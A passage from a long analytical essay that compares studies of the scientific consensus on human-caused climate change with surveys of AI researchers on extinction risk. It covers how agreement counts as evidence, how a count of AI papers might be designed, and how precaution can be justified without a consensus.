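The 14 percent response rate is no better than that of the AI Impacts surveys, but it weakens the result much less. Among authors who replied and whose papers took a position, 746 had endorsed human-caused warming and 28 had rejected it, a ratio of about 27 to 1. If the true share endorsing it were 90 percent, endorsing authors must have been three times as likely to reply as rejecting ones. If there were no majority, they must have been about 27 times as likely. On the AI Impacts general impact question, a difference of about 1.4 times in the likelihood of replying is enough to push the median below 5 percent. The abstract ratings had no non-response because they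 did not depend on authors replying.

### Counts before and after

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes published the first well-known paper count in *Science* in 2004. She examined 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 and found that 75 percent accepted the consensus view, 25 percent took no position and none rejected it. *Science* originally printed her search phrase as "climate change", then corrected it to "global climate change" in *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005). A search without the word "global" returns several times as many papers.

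Oreskes counted papers about the effects of climate change, or about ways to limit it, as accepting that humans cause it. Cook's volunteers did so only if the abstract implied it. Their sample included 894 abstracts from the same years that matched Oreskes's search phrase, and they judged that 28 percent endorsed the consensus and 72 percent took no position. Like Oreskes, they found none that rejected it. The share of endorsements in nearly the same set of papers was therefore 75 or 28 percent, depending on how readers classified abstracts that did not state a position. Authors rated 71 of these papers themselves and said that 69 percent endorsed human-caused warming, so Oreskes's assumption was probably closer to what the papers contained.

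In a 2008 count that Cook and colleagues discuss, Klaus-Martin Schulte classed 45 percent of 539 abstracts from 2004 to early 2007 as endorsements and 6 percent as rejections, so endorsements still outnumbered rejections by more than seven to one. Schulte found six explicit rejections, while Cook's volunteers found none for almost the same period and search phrase. Cook and colleagues suggest that their stricter rules may have led them to class more abstracts as taking no position.

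Lynas, Houlton and Perry published the most recent large count in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021). They searched the Web of Science for papers added from 2012 to November 2020, this time including "climate change" without "global" as a search term, and found 88,125. They drew 3,000 at random and excluded 282 as not about the climate itself. Of the remaining 2,718, four rejected human-caused warming.

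They report 99.85 percent when counting every paper that did not reject the proposition, and 99.53 percent using Cook's method, which leaves out papers with no position. The table shows the same three calculations for each count.

| Count | Papers | Endorsements among all papers | Endorsements among papers with a position | Papers that do not reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes, 2004 | 928 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
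| Cook and colleagues, abstracts | 11,944 | 32.6% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Cook and colleagues, authors' ratings | 2,142 | 62.7% | 97.2% | 98.2% |
| Lynas and colleagues, 2021 | 2,718 | 31.1% | 99.5% | 99.85% |

The first column of percentages varies by more than 40 points, while the other two vary by only about 3. Part of the rise from 97 to "over 99" percent comes from counting papers that state no position, so comparing the headline figures exaggerates the change between the two studies. By Cook's method, the share rose by 2.4 points.

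Lynas and colleagues prefer to count no-position papers as part of the consensus, because someone who doubted that humans cause climate change would be unlikely to keep publishing studies of its effects without raising the question. They also find it hard to tell an implied endorsement from no position, whereas a rejection is usually easy to recognise. They draw on the geologist James Powell, who argued that Cook's method would fail to find a consensus on evolution or plate tectonics, since hardly any biologists or geologists affirm them in print. Several of Cook's co-authors replied that the method would still detect implicit support, such as a paper on how colliding continents build mountains, which takes plate tectonics for granted.

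Both methods fail in extreme cases. If no paper in a field states or implies a position, Cook's method gives no result, because it divides zero by zero. Counting every paper that doesn't reject a proposition as accepting it finds complete agreement on anything that nobody mentions. It would find, for example, that climate papers all accept that there is life on Mars, because they don't deny it. Silence is good evidence of acceptance only if authors who disagreed would probably have said so. In climate science, authors' ratings of their own papers give some reason to think they would.

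Mark Lynas did all the ratings for his count himself, so no second rater could catch mistakes. Lynas's paper calls it "virtually certain" that more than 99.2 percent of climate papers do not dispute the consensus, but that calculation accounts only for sampling error in choosing 3,000 papers and assumes that he classified them all correctly.

The team also searched for sceptical papers. They trained a simple program on words common in the rejecting papers of Cook's study, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and used it to pick out the 1,000 papers most likely to be sceptical from the 88,125. Lynas judged 28 of these sceptical, and three more from the random sample brought the total to 31. There are probably more, since the random sample's rate of four in 3,000 would mean about 120 in the whole set. With so few cases, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 300, though even 300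 would be well under half a percent of the papers.

Cornell University, where two of the team worked, announced the result under the title *More than 99.9% of studies agree* (Ramanujan, 2021). That figure is slightly higher than the study's own estimate, and most of the papers Cornell described as agreeing took no position in their abstracts.

### How many ratings were wrong

The most detailed criticism of Cook's study is the economist Richard Tol's *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014). Tol accepts that humans are changing the climate and says he has "very little reason to doubt" the consensus, but he argues that Cook's team failed to demonstrate it.

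One of his arguments concerns mistakes by the raters. Twelve of the 24 volunteers did nearly all the work, about 1,900 ratings each, and may have grown tired. From how often the raters disagreed, Tol estimated that 6.7 percent of the final ratings were still wrong. He then assumed that correcting these would move abstracts between levels in the same overall pattern as the earlier corrections had, and concluded that the consensus would fall from 98 to 91 percent. (He starts from 98 because he leaves out the 40 uncertain abstracts.)

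Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) show in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* that Tol's calculation produces too many rejections. An error rate of 6.7 percent would mean about 534 mistakes among the 7,970 level 4 abstracts. Tol's calculation reclassifies 55 percent of those, or 293 abstracts, as rejections. But when raters had actually disagreed about a level 4 abstract, it ended up as a rejection only 1.8 percent of the time. At that rate, the 534 mistakes would yield about ten new rejections. With the observed pattern of corrections, the consensus stays within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1 percent.

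The reply is right, and the 91 percent figure should be dropped. Tol assumed that an abstract stating no position was about as likely to be a missed rejection as a missed endorsement, although the raters had found 50 times as many endorsements as rejections. Researchers' ratings of their own papers are a better guide to what the volunteers missed. Cook and colleagues apply those ratings to the whole sample and get 96.7 percent.

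Tol also found that the average rating drifted during the project by more than chance would explain. Cook's team answered that the average depends mostly on how many abstracts took no position, and that the share of endorsements among abstracts with a position did not drift. This also seems right. The team cited their university's ethics rules in refusing to release data that would identify individual raters, so outsiders still cannot test whether some volunteers consistently rated more generously than others.

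Such a test would be useful because the raters were not neutral. They had volunteered through a website that defends the consensus, which Cook and colleagues name as a possible source of bias. Cook also wanted the public to hear the result. In Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, he explains that people who think climate scientists agree are more likely to want action. Readers who distrust the AI surveys because of who paid for them should have a similar worry here, and they can address it in a similar way, by checking the evidence. The abstracts and their ratings are public, and researchers who rated their own papers produced the same result.

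Two years later, Tol's criticism was milder. His *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) asks the team to explain how they kept raters independent and what happened to abstracts missing from the data. The comment says that clarifying these points would "establish it as our best estimate of the consensus".

### Papers that were not about the cause

Tol's better argument is that most of the papers did not study why the planet is warming. A paper on carbon taxes assumes that emissions matter, but its author is an expert on taxes. The table, rearranged from figures in Tol's article, shows how much a paper's subject affected the result. It groups abstracts that expressed uncertainty with those that took no position, so its overall share is 98.0 percent rather than 97.1.

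| Subject | Endorse | No position or uncertain | Reject | Endorsements among those that endorse or reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of climate change | 1,235 | 4,528 | 17 | 98.6% |
| Ways to limit it | 1,912 | 1,471 | 3 | 99.8% |
| Methods and basic climate science | 580 | 1,359 | 54 | 91.5% |
| Climates of the distant past | 169 | 612 | 4 | 97.7% |
| All subjects | 3,896 | 7,970 | 78 | 98.0% |

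The last two subjects bear most directly on what causes warming. They supplied under a quarter of the abstracts but 58 of the 78 rejections, and their combined endorsement rate is 92.8 percent. Tol fairly describes Cook's result as "a vote of confidence" by the broader field in the smaller group of scientists who study the causes of warming, and this criticism is valid.

Tol overstates the disagreement when he adds that up to 10 percent of the relevant papers "explicitly disagree". His figure includes implied rejections, and to get it he assumes that raters wrongly found endorsements in these two subjects as often as he thinks they did in the others. In Cook's data, only 13 of the 2,778 abstracts in the two subjects explicitly reject human-caused warming.

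Lynas's sample allows the same check on newer papers. These two subjects again contained all four rejections, along with 212 endorsements, so 98.1 percent of the papers taking a position there endorsed the consensus. This figure rests on few papers, but it suggests that the consensus no longer depends much on including tax experts.

Tol also argues that Cook's sample was not representative, because searching for "climate change" instead of "global climate change" would have returned about four times as many papers. He thinks the resulting bias could run either way. Lynas and colleagues dropped "global" and found that Cook's search would have missed most of their sceptical papers. The narrower search therefore probably missed some dissent, but there was very little to find, since even the wider search produced only four rejections in 2,718 papers.

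### Causing some of the warming, or most of it

The lowest figure anyone has drawn from Cook's data is 0.3 percent. In *Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’*, Legates, Soon and colleagues (2015) say this is the share of papers that endorse the standard definition of the consensus, that humans have caused most of the warming since 1950. Christopher Monckton, a co-author, explains the calculation in *0.3% consensus, not 97.1%*. He reread the 64 abstracts at level 1, the only level that requires humans to be the main cause, accepted 41 of them, and divided that number by all 11,944 abstracts.

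The division makes the number meaningless as a measure of agreement, because it counts a paper on fish stocks that never mentions the cause of warming as failing to support the consensus. Skeptical Science's *The Cook et al. (2013) 97% consensus result is robust* points out that by the same method, only 0.08 percent of the papers say humans are causing less than half of the warming. A fair comparison would be between the papers that say "more than half" and those that say "less than half". On the counts in the table of levels, that is 64 against 9, or 88 percent. If Monckton's stricter reading of level 1 is right, it is 41 against 9, or 82 percent. Skeptical Science adds that among the papers rated by their own authors, 228 of the 237 that gave a human share put it above half, or 96 percent.

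But part of the criticism is correct. The 97.1 percent combines three levels of endorsement, and only the first is for abstracts that state how large the human contribution is. That level holds 64 of the 3,896 endorsements, less than 2 percent. The abstract ratings therefore do not support a claim that the economist David Friedman (2014) found in a later article by Cook and a colleague, that over 97 percent of the papers had endorsed human emissions as the "main cause" of warming.

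Some sceptics claim to belong to the 97 percent because they accept that humans cause a little warming. Skeptical Science replies that the raters counted any paper that minimised the human role as a rejection. Of five papers by the climate sceptic Roy Spencer, for example, they put four under no position and one under implicit rejection. This answers the sceptics who publish their doubts, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A paper that merely says emissions "contribute" to climate change counts as an endorsement, whether its author thinks humans cause 30 or 100 percent of the warming.

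The safe reading of the abstracts is that humans are causing global warming, without specifying how much of the warming they cause. Evidence that scientists think humans are the main cause has to come from other sources, including the authors' ratings and the polls.

### Asking the scientists

An earlier 97 percent figure came from a poll that Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published in 2009. They invited 10,257 Earth scientists, mostly at American universities and government laboratories, and 3,146 answered, a response rate of 31 percent. One question was whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor" in changing average global temperatures. Eighty-two percent of all respondents said yes.

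The 97 percent comes from a much smaller group, the 79 respondents who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. Of the 77 who answered the question, 75 said yes (97.4 percent). If they were a random sample of such specialists, the true share would probably be between about 91 and 99 percent. Two different answers would have changed the result by more than 2 points, so its close match with Cook's figure is partly luck.

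The comparison between groups is the most informative part of the study, though critics often mention the 77 as if the other 3,000 answers had been thrown away. Agreement was highest among the people who knew most about the subject. Only 47 percent of economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits, said yes, compared with 64 percent of meteorologists, though just 36 meteorologists answered.

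In 2012, Bart Verheggen led a more demanding poll for PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. PBL's *Climate science survey* (2015) reports that 1,868 of the roughly 6,550 people contacted, or 29 percent, answered the first question. Most had written papers that matched Cook's search terms. PBL also invited about 200 people who had signed public statements against mainstream climate science, so that the main criticisms would be represented. They made up almost 5 percent of respondents, and about half of them had never published on climate change in a peer-reviewed journal.

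Verheggen's team asked how much humans had contributed to recent warming. According to PBL's *Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming*, 90 percent of respondents with more than ten peer-reviewed climate papers explicitly agreed that greenhouse gases from human activity were the dominant cause. Agreement again rose with expertise. The figure is lower than 97 percent for at least two reasons. "Dominant" is a stronger word than "significant", and the organisers had invited known opponents, most of whom a random sample would have missed.

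*Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) repeated the 2009 poll ten years later and found that between 91 and 100 percent of Earth scientists accepted human-caused warming, depending on the group. Of the 153 people whose expertise in climate science the team had independently confirmed, 151 (98.7 percent) said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. Those who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years were unanimous. Acceptance among meteorologists rose from 64 percent in the first poll to 91 percent.

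The 2019 result is better evidence than the 2009 poll for the strong form of the claim, because "mostly" excludes anyone who thinks humans are a minor cause. The agreement is also no longer limited to specialists, since even the least convinced group in 2019 was more united than Earth scientists as a whole were in 2009.

Response rates of around 30 percent are about twice those of the AI Impacts surveys, but most of the people invited still did not reply. Climate sceptics may well avoid a poll on the subject. As with the authors' ratings, the bias would have to be large to matter. Of the specialists who replied, 75 agreed and 2 did not, so for the true share to be 90 percent, those who agreed would have to have been about four times as likely to reply.

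The reason agreement rises with expertise is less clear. Studying the evidence may convince people, or people who doubt that humans are warming the planet may choose a different career. The same uncertainty applies to the finding that AI researchers who know more about AI safety worry more about catastrophe. For climate, the change among meteorologists slightly favours the first explanation because it occurred within one profession over ten years. However, different people answered the two polls, and very few answered the first.

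In another study, published in 2010, William Anderegg and colleagues inferred researchers' views from public records instead of surveying them. They classified 908 researchers with at least 20 climate papers each by whether they had helped write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, or had signed public statements for or against its conclusions. About 90 percent of the 908 supported the IPCC's conclusions, as did between 97 and 98 percent of those who had published the most climate papers. This method avoided nonresponse, but it left out researchers who had never taken a public stand, and those may be the least certain.

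### What the 97 percent does not cover

All of these studies concern the past and present. They measure agreement on whether the planet has been warming and whether humans are a cause, or the main cause. None of the seven levels in Cook's study concerns how much warmer the planet will get, how much harm this will do or what governments should do about it.

People on both sides have stretched the result. A message posted in Barack Obama's name in 2013 said that 97 percent of scientists agree climate change is "real, man-made and dangerous". Monckton correctly objects that Cook's team never tested the "dangerous" part. Lynas and colleagues make a similar leap when they conclude that their own paper helps confirm there is "no remaining scientific uncertainty about the urgency and gravity" of cutting emissions. They sorted abstracts by their position on the cause of warming, which can't show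 how urgent the problem is.

Much other research examines the harm that warming does, and the IPCC assesses it at length. But scientists who agree about the cause may still disagree about the harm. Stephen Farnsworth and Robert Lichter put both questions to 489 members of two American scientific societies, for meteorology and geophysics, in a survey published in 2012. The survey's figures appear in a reader's comment on the Skeptical Science page. Eighty-four percent said that human-caused warming was occurring. Respondents then rated the likely effects over the next 50 to 100 years, if current trends continued, on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 10 (catastrophic).

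| Rating of the likely effects | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 13% |
| 4 to 7 | 44% |
| 8 to 10 | 41% |
| Don't know | 2% |

Only about two-fifths of these respondents were doing research on climate change, and the specialists may have agreed more with each other. But of all the questions in these studies, the one about future harm is the most similar to what AI Impacts asks about AI, and the answers to it were spread across the whole scale.

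## When agreement is evidence, and whether AI papers could be counted

Counting papers or polling scientists can show that scientists agree, but not that they are right. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A few blamed bacteria instead and made little headway. In 1984 one of them, Barry Marshall, deliberately infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics. In 2005 Marshall and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

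Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) traces the mistaken consensus against the bacterial theory to several unrelated causes that happened to favor the same conclusion. A prominent scientist had published a paper in 1954 that seemed to refute the theory. Accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies also had little reason to support a one-off cure while they were selling patented antacids that patients took continually.

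Miller holds that agreement is evidence for a claim only if the best explanation of the agreement is that the people involved know the claim to be true. They might instead agree by luck, because they share a bias, or because they are only pretending to agree. In a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on radiation, for example, leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

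These rival explanations are less likely when the people who agree share standards, when several kinds of evidence seem to support the same claim, and when those people have different backgrounds and interests. Each condition is a matter of degree. If a consensus meets none of them, the claim may still be true, but the agreement is no extra reason to believe it.

### Shared standards

People can agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it means. Miller's example is a 1994 United Nations conference on population, whose final document left terms such as "family planning" vague enough for very different governments to accept it.

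Climate scientists had to work out common methods before they could agree that the planet was warming. Many early temperature readings came from a few places, mostly in Europe, and scientists spent years working out how to calculate a global average from them. Oreskes writes in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* that most climate scientists have satisfied themselves that the warming in these records is real.

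Researchers have no comparable methods for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. *Solving the Right Problem*, a literature review of the ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe, warns that the field has no consolidated overview of them, so people may be working from different or unexamined assumptions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found no shared definition of AI. Some definitions compare machines with people at particular tasks, while others include consciousness or sentience. Two survey respondents who both answer 5 percent might therefore have very different machines in mind.

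Some people who take the danger seriously accept this. In *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus*, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a common concern, asked whether experts agree as much about AI risk as about climate change. One reply began "There isn't" and added that AI risk is not yet a field of study in the way climate science is, so it is unclear who the experts are.

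### Independent lines of evidence

The evidence for warming comes from thermometers, tree rings, ice cores, boreholes and coral reefs. An error in reading tree rings would not also affect thermometers, so their agreement is hard to explain unless the planet has warmed. As evidence of the cause, Oreskes cites predictions that came true. In the early twentieth century the chemist Svante Arrhenius predicted from the physics of carbon dioxide that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. In 1980 Suki Manabe predicted that the warming would be strongest near the poles, because melting ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Manabe's prediction is especially good evidence because few people would have guessed it without the theory.

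Large numbers do not make evidence independent. Oreskes describes how volunteers ran one climate model thousands of times on home computers. Nearly every run showed warming, but Oreskes calls the runs "variations on a theme", since a mistake in the model's basic design would affect them all. The same problem arises if most of the 1,321 researchers who answered the AI advances question had heard the same few arguments. Miller quotes an extreme case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which disciples blindly follow a guru and their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

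The case for extinction risk from AI rests mostly on theoretical arguments, analogies and experiments with present systems. These are different kinds of evidence, but each also depends on an assumption about what much more powerful systems will be like, and the same mistaken assumption could undermine all three. Bareis and colleagues are harsher, finding "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" in the papers they read. But they covered only part of the literature, because they searched for peer-reviewed articles and much AI safety research appears as preprints or blog posts.

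Miller's condition also requires that a group not ignore evidence that seems to count against its view. AI researchers do not yet share a view that could be tested in this way. They disagree, for instance, about whether advanced systems will tend to seek power.

In The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Do We Ignore the Dire Warnings of Scientists?* (2019), Oreskes says that scientists' vetting of one another's claims matters at least as much as following the scientific method. A survey respondent who answers 5 percent doesn't have to defend that number to a reviewer. Climate polls have the same weakness, but they ask about a conclusion that scientists had already argued over in journals for decades. Drawing on the history of the IPCC, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the machine learning conference NeurIPS organise a similar vetting process for AI policy.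 A statement on extinction risk that had survived such a process would be much better evidence than another survey.

### Different backgrounds and interests

Miller imagines a consensus that secondhand smoke does not cause lung cancer. Studies of several kinds support it, and none has an obvious flaw, but it turns out that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The companies' funding is then a better explanation for the agreement than secondhand smoke being harmless.

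On climate, some people who accepted the basic facts had reason to wish them false. Oreskes notes that in 1997 BP's John Browne called rising carbon dioxide and rising temperatures "two stark facts", though he did not concede there that one caused the other. Oil companies and political groups had the money and the motive to find mistakes in the science, and Oreskes considers their repeated failure perhaps the strongest argument for the science. But a later version of *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* cautions that showing the critics to be politically or financially motivated doesn't prove the consensus correct.

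The same caution applies to AI, where each side questions the other's motives. AI companies would lose money if governments restricted their products, and people who work on preventing catastrophe depend on donors who fear one. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents in industry and in universities had the same median of 5 percent on the extinction questions, so employment by AI companies does not seem to explain the answers. But nearly all the respondents had the same kind of technical training, only a small minority were women, and some critics of the questions declined to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, whom Scientific American interviewed. AI researchers come closer to meeting this condition than to meeting the other two. However, diversity only makes an agreement more convincing, and the extinction estimates are too far apart to count as an agreement.

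### How much will the ice sheets melt?

Comparing extinction estimates with the consensus on the cause of warming is not quite fair, since the estimates concern the future and the consensus concerns the past. Oreskes says climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate but still debate the "tempo and mode", meaning how fast it will change and in what way. A closer counterpart to the AI surveys is a study in which climate experts estimated an uncertain future harm.

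For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level. They had invited 31 people active in the field, and five of the nine who did not take part chose not to. The 22 specialists met for two days, in Washington or near London. They discussed the questions as a group, answered them privately over six to eight hours, and could revise their answers after seeing the first results, though few did.

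The table shows the combined estimates for 2100, counting from 2000, for two levels of warming above pre-industrial temperatures.

| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | Middle two-thirds of the estimate | Middle 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 12 to 53 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 22 to 112 cm | 7 to 178 cm |

In the 5°C scenario, the high end of the widest range is 25 times the low end. The range combines each expert's own uncertainty with the differences between experts, so it can't be compared directly with the spread of the AI answers. The disagreement is clearer in the experts' answers about why West Antarctica had been losing ice faster. Seven mostly blamed natural variation, seven gave more weight to outside causes such as warming, and eight weighted the two equally. They agreed much more about Greenland, where 18 of the 22 largely or entirely blamed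 outside causes.

The uncertainty had also grown since a similar exercise in 2012, even though research on ice sheets had advanced a great deal. Bamber and colleagues call this "negative learning", when scientists discover that a problem is more complicated than they had thought. Experts can also differ from the official assessment. In a larger survey, *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300* (Horton, Khan and colleagues, 2020), experts gave a 45 percent chance that seas would rise more than 98 centimetres by 2100 if emissions stayed high, while the IPCC's range implied about 17 percent.

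Wide disagreement about future harm is normal even in a mature science, so the spread of AI researchers' answers does not show that their concern is foolish. But it does mean that their estimates are not a consensus, just as glaciologists have no consensus on how much ice will melt.

The ice-sheet estimates have one great advantage over the AI estimates because Bamber and colleagues tested their experts. Each expert answered 16 questions from the field whose true answers the organisers could look up. For each question, the expert gave a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall between the low and high values 90 percent of the time. Experts whose ranges missed the truth so often that bad luck was a very unlikely explanation got no weight in the final result, and only eight experts passed.

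Such weighting can make a large difference. In a trial with nine experts that the team described to participants beforehand, the average rise for 3°C of warming was 61.5 centimetres when everyone counted equally and 33.5 when the experts were weighted by their performance. AI Impacts counts all its respondents equally, and nobody knows whether weighting them by a similar test would raise or lower its median. The closest AI counterpart in form is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds.

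Bamber and colleagues also learned that one of their specialists had a different idea of the physical processes and another had misunderstood the starting values, so they left out the affected answers. If people can misunderstand questions they spend two days on, some who spent 16 minutes on the whole AI Impacts survey surely misunderstood theirs, and there is no way to tell which people did.

The test questions don't remove every doubt. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes that expert probabilities are valuable when the experts can be checked against known data, but that such checks are hard for unprecedented events with poorly understood causes. An expert who knows last year's ice loss may still be wrong about the collapse of an ice sheet. The problem is worse for extinction, since glaciologists can at least measure current melting.

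### Designing a count of AI papers

Researchers could instead follow Cook and colleagues and sort AI papers by the position they take on extinction. Nobody appears to have published such a count, but it is possible to work out what one would involve.

The *proposition* has to be one that a paper can clearly support or contradict. "AI poses a risk of extinction" is too weak, because almost anyone could accept it. A better version is "there is at least a 1 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century". The 1 percent threshold is arbitrary, but setting it in advance would stop the raters from choosing one that gives the result they want.

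The raters could then use *categories* like these:

| Position | What puts a paper there |
|---|---|
| Endorses, with a number | Puts the chance at 1 percent or more |
| Endorses, without a number | Calls extinction from AI a serious risk |
| Implies endorsement | Makes sense only if the risk is serious |
| None | Does not address the question |
| Uncertain | Argues that nobody can estimate the chance |
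| Implies rejection | Treats the fear as groundless in passing |
| Rejects, without a number | Calls extinction from AI impossible or negligible |
| Rejects, with a number | Puts the chance below 1 percent |

Implied endorsement would be the hardest category to apply. Most endorsements in Cook's count were of this kind, but AI papers seldom imply a position as clearly as papers on cutting carbon emissions do. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may help prevent a catastrophe, but it also makes a better product. A researcher who thinks extinction is impossible could have written a paper on it, so raters would have to guess at motives or ask the authors.

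The choice of papers would matter even more. A random sample from the large machine learning venues would represent the field, but almost all the papers would be about something else. Searching for "existential risk" would find more papers that take a position on the risk, most of them by people especially interested in the subject. Bareis and colleagues, for example, found 233 records and kept 81 papers, leaving out those that mentioned existential risk only briefly. This was sensible for a review of how people argue about the risk, but it would make a count misleading, because brief mentions would show what ordinary researchers take for granted.

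The closest study to such a count so far addresses a different question. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers to see how researchers in AI safety and AI ethics treat one another's work. The 1,775 ethics papers came from two conferences. AI safety has no dedicated peer-reviewed conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly the paper engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

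By these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers did not engage substantially with the other field. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without really connecting them, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compare the papers' stances on risks and remedies, but they wanted to find common ground between the two research communities, and their figures do not show how many papers predict extinction.

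Their study is still useful to anyone planning a count. It shows that a language model can score the full texts of thousands of papers, whereas Cook's volunteers read only abstracts. People would need to check a sample of the model's ratings. The study also suggests that most papers would take no position on extinction, since even researchers who specialise in the dangers of AI seldom discuss their best-known disagreement.

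### An invented 95 percent

Suppose that someone carries out the count on 10,000 papers. All the figures in this example are invented. The raters find that 9,600 papers take no position, 380 endorse a serious risk of extinction and 20 reject it. Leaving out the papers with no position, as Cook's team did, gives

380 / (380 + 20) = 95%

A newspaper could then report in a headline that 95 percent of AI papers with a position on the matter affirm a serious risk of extinction. But those papers make up only 3.8 percent of all the papers, and the papers that take no position don't show what their authors think.

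Suppose also that each paper has a different author, and that only 3,000 of the 10,000 authors believe the risk is serious. Then about 13 percent of the believers (380 of 3,000) stated their view in their paper, compared with 0.3 percent of the doubters (20 of 7,000). Because believers were about 44 times as likely as doubters to do so, the count would show 95 percent agreement in a field where 70 percent disagree.

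A ratio of 44 is plausible. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to write about it, while someone who thinks the idea is silly will usually write about something else. Astronomers seldom publish papers against astrology, so a count of papers on whether the planets shape people's lives might find that most endorse the idea. There is also a research field devoted to extinction and similar disasters. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field has grown considerably over two decades. Its members, like the attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, chose to work on preventing such disasters.

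The same objection applies to the climate counts. Cook's volunteers found 3,896 endorsements and 78 rejections. Even if 70 percent of the authors had doubted that humans cause warming, the count could have come out this way, as long as believers were about 117 times as likely as doubters to reveal their view. That ratio is larger than the one in the AI example, but the arithmetic alone can't rule it out. People who accept that humans are warming the planet are also more likely to study how to stop it.

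Other researchers asked the scientists directly, which is the best evidence against a hidden majority of doubters. In the 2019 poll of Earth scientists, at least 91 percent of every group accepted human-caused warming, including groups that do not specialise in climate. A majority of doubters would have shown up in that poll unless nearly all of them had refused to answer. The equivalent check on the invented AI count would be the AI Impacts surveys, where between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put the risk at 10 percent or more. The surveys concern a slightly different event and a different threshold from the count, but they show far less than 95 percent agreement that the risk is large.

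Climate sceptics also have more to write about. A scientist who thinks the sun is causing global warming can publish measurements of the sun, and would become famous if the result were convincing. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction has no similar measurement to publish. A lack of dissenting papers is therefore better evidence of agreement in climate science than in AI. Climate papers often leave out the cause of warming because their readers already accept it, whereas AI papers may not mention extinction because their authors have never thought about it.

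### Acting without a consensus

Many people who worry about AI would say that none of this matters for policy, because a modest chance of a very great loss can justify precautions even if experts disagree. Coastal planners already reason this way. According to a slide presenting Bamber's ice-sheet study, there is a 10 percent chance that seas will rise by more than 6.5 feet (about 2 metres) by 2100, and coastal decisions take too long to wait for the science to become clear. In a University of Bristol news release, Bamber's co-author Willy Aspinall warns that planning only for the "likely" range gives a poor idea of the true risks. A consensus would not be enough to settle policy either. Oreskes says that climate science identifies a problem but not which policy to pursue.

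The argument can be put as a formula. A precaution is worth its cost *C* if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *r* is the share of that probability the precaution removes, and *L* is the loss if the disaster happens. Suppose a flood would cost a town $1 billion, and a $50 million sea wall would remove nine-tenths of the risk. The wall is worth building if the chance of the flood is above 5.6 percent (50 ÷ 900). At 10 percent the town should build it, although the flood will probably never come. Nobody has to agree that it will.

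Few people dispute that extinction would be an enormous loss, but it is harder to judge how much would be lost by trying to prevent it. On the general impact question, the median probability was higher for an extremely good outcome than for an extremely bad one. Anyone who uses the figure for the bad outcome to argue for delaying advanced AI should also count the benefits that people would have to wait for. Extinction would be worse than waiting because it is permanent, but this supports a delay only if the delay is temporary and makes the technology safer. Critics cited by Bareis and colleagues also object that focusing on a hypothetical disaster takes attention and money away from harms that are already happening.

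The argument also works only if the estimate of *p* has some connection to the facts. A made-up probability of extinction can justify almost any precaution, but one could justify the opposite policy by making up a probability that humanity will die of a plague that only advanced AI could have stopped. A government would then have no basis for choosing between the two.

Goldman's work suggests a way to test for that connection. He argues that a person's agreement supports a claim only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a minister puts the chance that AI will cause extinction at 1 percent, based on other evidence. If researchers are four times as likely to give their survey answers if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, the minister should raise the estimate to about 4 percent (odds of 1 to 99 become 4 to 99). If they would give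 the same answers either way, the estimate should stay at 1 percent, however many of them reply.

Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Researchers know things that bear on the danger, such as how hard it is to make a system behave as intended, so their answers are probably not pure noise. But the median for the extremely bad outcome stayed the same between 2016 and 2023, although AI changed enormously in those years. Good and bad news may have cancelled out, and respondents' preference for round numbers may have hidden small changes. The median would probably also have stayed the same if many respondents were answering 5 percent out of habit.

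Even if the answers were pure noise, that would not mean the risk is zero. The minister would still have the 1 percent, or whatever other estimate the arguments and experiments support, and that might justify some precautions, though the survey would add nothing to the case for them.

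## How the figures are quoted in public argument

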